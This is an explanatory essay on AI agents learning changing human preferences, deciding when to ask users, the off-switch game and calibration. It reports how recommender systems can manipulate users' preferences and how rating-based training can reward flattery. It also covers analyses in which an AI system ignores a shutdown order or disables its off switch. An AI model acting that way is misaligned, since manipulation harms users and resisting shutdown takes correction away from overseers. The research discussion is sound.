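Steering can change people's preferences as well as their actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he comes to believe them and wants more. He rates the first recommendation at −100 and each later one at +100. If the system makes at least three recommendations, it gets a higher total rating by converting him than by leaving him alone.

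Bob's behaviour may be easy to predict both before and after the change. It is unclear whether the system should serve the values he had when he objected or the ones he has now that he is satisfied. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules for deciding this and found a serious weakness in each. People's changing answers in experiments raise a similar question, but here the system caused the change.

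| Whose judgment the system follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Rewards any influence the user later approves of |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in views the user would have outgrown |
| Those the user would have formed without the system | Gives up on helping the user improve on them |
| The user's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
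| The user's right now, ignoring the future | Still rewards some influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of the user, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the user could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Following a person's original wishes can serve them badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek has one greatest ambition, to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He becomes one and hates it. A system that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

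Making a system ignore the future isn't a reliable solution either. It removes the reward for slowly changing Bob, but it also makes the system ignore the long-term harm of clickbait, which gets attention today but loses the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods already resemble some of these rules. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks follow the user's judgment at each moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to following their judgment at the end, and this training can reward flattery.

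The last rule in the table allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. That might permit some teaching or therapy, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule will be best in all cases. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

A system that observes only behaviour may not be able to tell helping someone from manipulating them, though friends usually can. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows someone a manipulative advertisement, observes her buying the product and infers that she likes it. But her purchase is equally consistent with her never having wanted the product and the advertisement having overridden her judgment.

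## Asking, estimating uncertainty and deferring

An agent that can't work out what its user wants from her past behaviour can often ask her. In the Dutch contest to predict births, people's answers to a single question about their plans were more accurate than most of the models. How much the limits on prediction matter therefore depends on whether the agent may ask, how much a question burdens the user, and how reliable her answer is.

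### What a question is worth

Suppose an agent finds a hotel deal that its user can't cancel. Booking is worth 10 points to her if she wants the room and -40 if she doesn't, while doing nothing is worth 0. The agent estimates an 85% chance that she wants it.

Booking without asking is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 points on average. If the agent asks first and books only if she says yes, it still gains the 10 points in 85% of cases and avoids the loss in the rest. That is worth 8.5 points, minus the cost of interrupting her. If her answer is right only 90% of the time, the agent will miss some good bookings and make a few bad ones, so asking is worth

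0.9 × 0.85 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 40 = 7.05

points, again minus the cost of the interruption. Asking is better than booking outright if it costs less than 6 points, or less than 4.55 with the less reliable answers. At a cost of 1 point, a reliably answered question brings the total to 7.5, which is what booking outright would be worth if the chance that she wanted the room were 95%.

More generally, if p is the chance that she wants the action, L is the loss if she doesn't, and c is the cost of asking, a reliable answer saves (1 − p) × L on average. The agent should act without asking only if this is less than c, which means that p must be above 1 − c/L. With a question that costs 1 point, the thresholds are:

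| Loss if she doesn't want it | Chance needed to act without asking |
|---|---|
| 2 points (she can cancel for a small fee) | 50% |
| 10 points | 90% |
| 40 points | 97.5% |
| 1,000 points | 99.9% |

The gain doesn't appear in the formula because an agent that asks gets it too. The harm from a mistake matters instead, and that harm is usually smaller if she can reverse the mistake. A model that is right 80% of the time may be good enough to buy refundable train tickets, but even 99% accuracy may not be good enough to sell her house.

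Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer, not counting the burden of asking, the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Researchers now build it into language-model agents. The agent in *Value of Information* (2026) estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the highest-scoring question if its score is positive. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule that penalizes only longer messages. Both methods depend on good estimates of the probabilities and the stakes.

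### The off-switch game

The same calculation appears in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, which asks when an AI system would have a reason to let a person overrule it. A robot's only goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her either approve it or switch the robot off. U is the value of the action to her. If she approves whenever U is positive and refuses whenever it is negative, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

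Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

In the hotel example these are 8.5 and 6, so Δ, the difference between asking for free and booking outright, is 6. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's estimates leave some chance of the action being good and some of it being bad. Such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working even if no programmed rule requires it.

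This result requires the robot to be uncertain and the human to be reasonably reliable. If the robot is certain that the action is good, waiting for the human's decision can't help, and it does harm whenever she refuses by mistake. If her choices have nothing to do with what is good for her, they contain no useful information. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

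For people between these extremes, they assume that errors follow the formula from the kidney experiments, so people err mostly when little is at stake. (Preference reversals and other systematic errors don't fit this assumption.) Waiting then becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows. But making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it bad at choosing which actions to propose.

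### Objections to the off-switch result

An AI may do better by not deferring to a person, even one who is quite reliable. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a robot, Rob, that may book a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is, by Rob's estimate, equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while following her answer is worth 40.5 if she never errs. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

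In the earlier example, by contrast, a free question is worth asking unless her answers are wrong more than 41% of the time, because the agent is less sure and a mistake would do more harm. Whether a system defers therefore depends on its initial estimates of what people want. As Neth points out, the off-switch game appealed to researchers because nobody knows how to specify human values correctly, and specifying the right initial estimates is presumably just as hard.

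Rob could also listen to Alice without being bound by her answer. Her answer then can't make his decision worse on average, but he may ignore it. If her answers are wrong 2% of the time, Rob books the hotel even if she says no.

Programmers can make mistakes too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a system with a 10% chance of containing an error that reverses the sign of something the human values. The faulty version ignores an order to shut down, and the possible loss is so large that no strategy gives the human a positive result on average. A hard-coded rule to obey the order fixes this, unless the system can avoid the situations in which the rule applies. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a robot and a human each see only part of the situation, the robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly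 rational.

Deference may also be temporary. As a robot learns more about someone's values, it has less to gain from waiting for her approval. This is harmless if it has learned her values correctly, but it can't identify them from behaviour alone, so it could become certain of the wrong ones and have no reason to accept correction. Defenders of the approach reply that the fault would then lie in how the robot learns, not in making it uncertain. That is fair, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else, including the learning, has gone wrong.

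These objections all concern whether a system has its own reasons to defer. Developers of today's shopping agents can simply require approval for every purchase, and use the value of asking to decide when to relax that requirement.

### Choosing informative questions

If an agent can ask only a few questions, it should choose ones whose answers will improve many later decisions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), language models interviewed users by showing them examples to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended ones. A model then predicted each user's other judgments from the transcript.

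Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) write in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* that language models struggle to quantify their own uncertainty and to ask informative questions. In their system, the language model identifies which features of the options might matter and puts the questions into everyday words, but a statistical method guides the choice of what to ask.

A language model can also supply a starting guess about a new user. In *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026), the model estimates trade-offs, such as how much the user would pay to save an hour of travel, and a statistical model updates these estimates after each choice the user makes. The starting guess was about as useful as survey data from 6 to 40 other users, so it helps most when a new service has few users to learn from.

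Active learning means choosing each question based on the previous answers. If a woman's choices already show that she cares more about years of life gained than about waiting time, the next question can test something else. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared random questions with two kinds of active learning on simulated people who made up to 50 choices between pairs of cases. The more successful kind was a Bayesian method that looks for the question on which the rules still consistent with a person's answers give the most divided predictions.

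| Complication | Bayesian method compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Noisy answers, mostly on close calls | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Weights that vary from one question to the next | About the same, except when the variation was small |
| A change of rule, with five facts per case | Usually better, after a delay |
| A change of rule, with ten facts per case | Often no better, and sometimes worse |
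| Many facts missing from the model | About the same |

The top row is reassuring because the most informative questions are often close calls, on which people are least consistent. The failures after a change of rule occur because the method has spent its early questions refining a rule that the person no longer follows, and the old answers still influence what it asks next. When cases had ten facts and the rule changed after 20 or 30 questions, neither kind of active learning overtook random questions by the end.

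This matters for moral choices because many participants in the kidney experiments came to use simpler rules with practice. But such failures may be less common with real people, because the simulated people changed their rules all at once, while most real participants seemed to drift only slightly over a week or so. An agent could also occasionally repeat an old question to check whether the answer has changed.

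### Replacing people's answers with simulated ones

Asking people would matter less if simulations could replace some of them. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this for researchers estimating an average, such as the average effect of wording on people's choices. They call a simulation "statistically substitutable" if using it lets researchers ask fewer people without making the estimate less precise or less valid.

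Prediction-powered inference combines real and simulated answers. Researchers simulate a large group, measure the simulation's average error on the people they actually asked, and correct the estimate by that amount. The correction removes bias, but the estimate becomes more precise only if the simulation predicts which individuals will give higher or lower answers. With unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate can fall by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. In an experiment, researchers have to measure ρ among people in the same condition, because otherwise it would partly reflect the effect of the experiment.

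The team reconstructed 12 experiments from the *Twin-2K-500* dataset, with simulations by GPT-4.1-mini. The median correlation was 0.028. In one experiment on framing, the simulated effect (0.94 standard deviations) was close to the real one (0.76), but the correlation was 0.003. The simulation had captured how people respond on average but almost nothing about how they differ. The highest correlation of the 12 was 0.26, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%.

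The researchers then supposed that a study had recruited only 90% of the people it needed. To make up for the missing 10%, the correlation ρ would have to be above about 0.32, so that ρ² exceeded 0.1. In 500 repetitions of each experiment at its original size, the simulations never made up the shortfall.

Many of these experiments had little to do with the information in people's profiles, so the team added an easier test about how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.22, and the largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%. Real answers from 500 people corrected most of GPT-5.4's average error but couldn't add the information about individuals that the simulations lacked.

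The number of interviews that simulations can save depends heavily on the question. On the established survey questions that Park and colleagues used, simulations correlated with people's answers at about 0.64, which would allow up to about 40% fewer interviews. Simulations might therefore save some interviews about familiar attitudes, but there is little evidence that they can for reactions to something new.

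### Are the stated probabilities right?

An agent that decides when to ask needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Its probabilities are well calibrated if the things it rates as 85% likely happen about 85% of the time. Suppose the agent in the hotel example puts the chance at 98% when it is really 85%. By its own estimate, asking would save only 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, less than the 1 point it loses by asking, so it books the room. It gets 2.5 points on average, when asking would have given it 7.5.

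Language models tend to make this kind of mistake. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found them overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. Predicting an individual is usually hard. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models predict whether users of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given 3 to 72 of the user's earlier reactions. The researchers measured calibration by sorting the predictions into ten bands by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

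| Method | Accuracy | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the user's past reactions that were likes | 59.0% | 6.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B, untrained on the task | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Ministral 3 8B, trained on other users | 75.8% | 0.6 points |

The untrained model's probabilities were worse than a constant 50% by the researchers' measure of squared error. A version less than half the size was less accurate but better calibrated. Training on about 3,200 other users nearly eliminated the gap between confidence and accuracy, even though the model was still wrong about a quarter of the time. An agent with such a model could act when the model's confidence is high and ask the user when it isn't. But the gap is an average over all users, so a model with a small gap can still be overconfident about people with unusual tastes.

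More information about a person can make overconfidence worse. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 when it had more context. Calibration also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared methods of simulating people's survey answers and found the best calibration when models wrote out a probability for each possible answer. The probabilities that models assign internally to each answer were often poorly calibrated.

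### When asking fails

Sometimes a person can't answer before a decision is due, for example because they are unconscious, asleep or on a plane. The agent then has only its prediction and whatever the person said earlier, so the limits on prediction matter most in these cases.

Frequent questions are a problem even when the user is available. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can ask her, search her records for the answer, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that her emails contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance.

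An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so agents that consider only their own tasks can't always get the order right. In simulations, a policy that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other had total costs 18% to 31% lower on average than three standard rules for when to ask.

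That model assumes her answers are always correct, but someone who gets 50 requests a day may start approving them without reading them. If she approves everything, asking about the hotel is worth 2.5 points minus the penalty for asking, which is worse than not asking.

Asking a person about her preferences can also shape them. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that users often have no settled preference and that agents should help them form one. Some users can do this by looking at examples, while others first need to learn about the subject. Such help is useful to someone buying her first bicycle, but the agent chooses the examples and explanations, so it can influence what she ends up wanting. Neth notes that even a simple proposal might change a person's preferences. An agent that treats her approval as proof of a good prediction could then overestimate how well it knows her.

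People's moral answers can also change within days, which makes asking less valuable but often still worthwhile. If the user's answer about the hotel were right only 80% of the time, asking would be worth 5.6 points minus the penalty for asking, still well above the 2.5 points from booking without asking. Asking again a few days later can help with random errors, but not with a bias that affects both answers. If her two answers differ, she may not have decided what she wants. The agent should then wait if the decision is irreversible and can be delayed.
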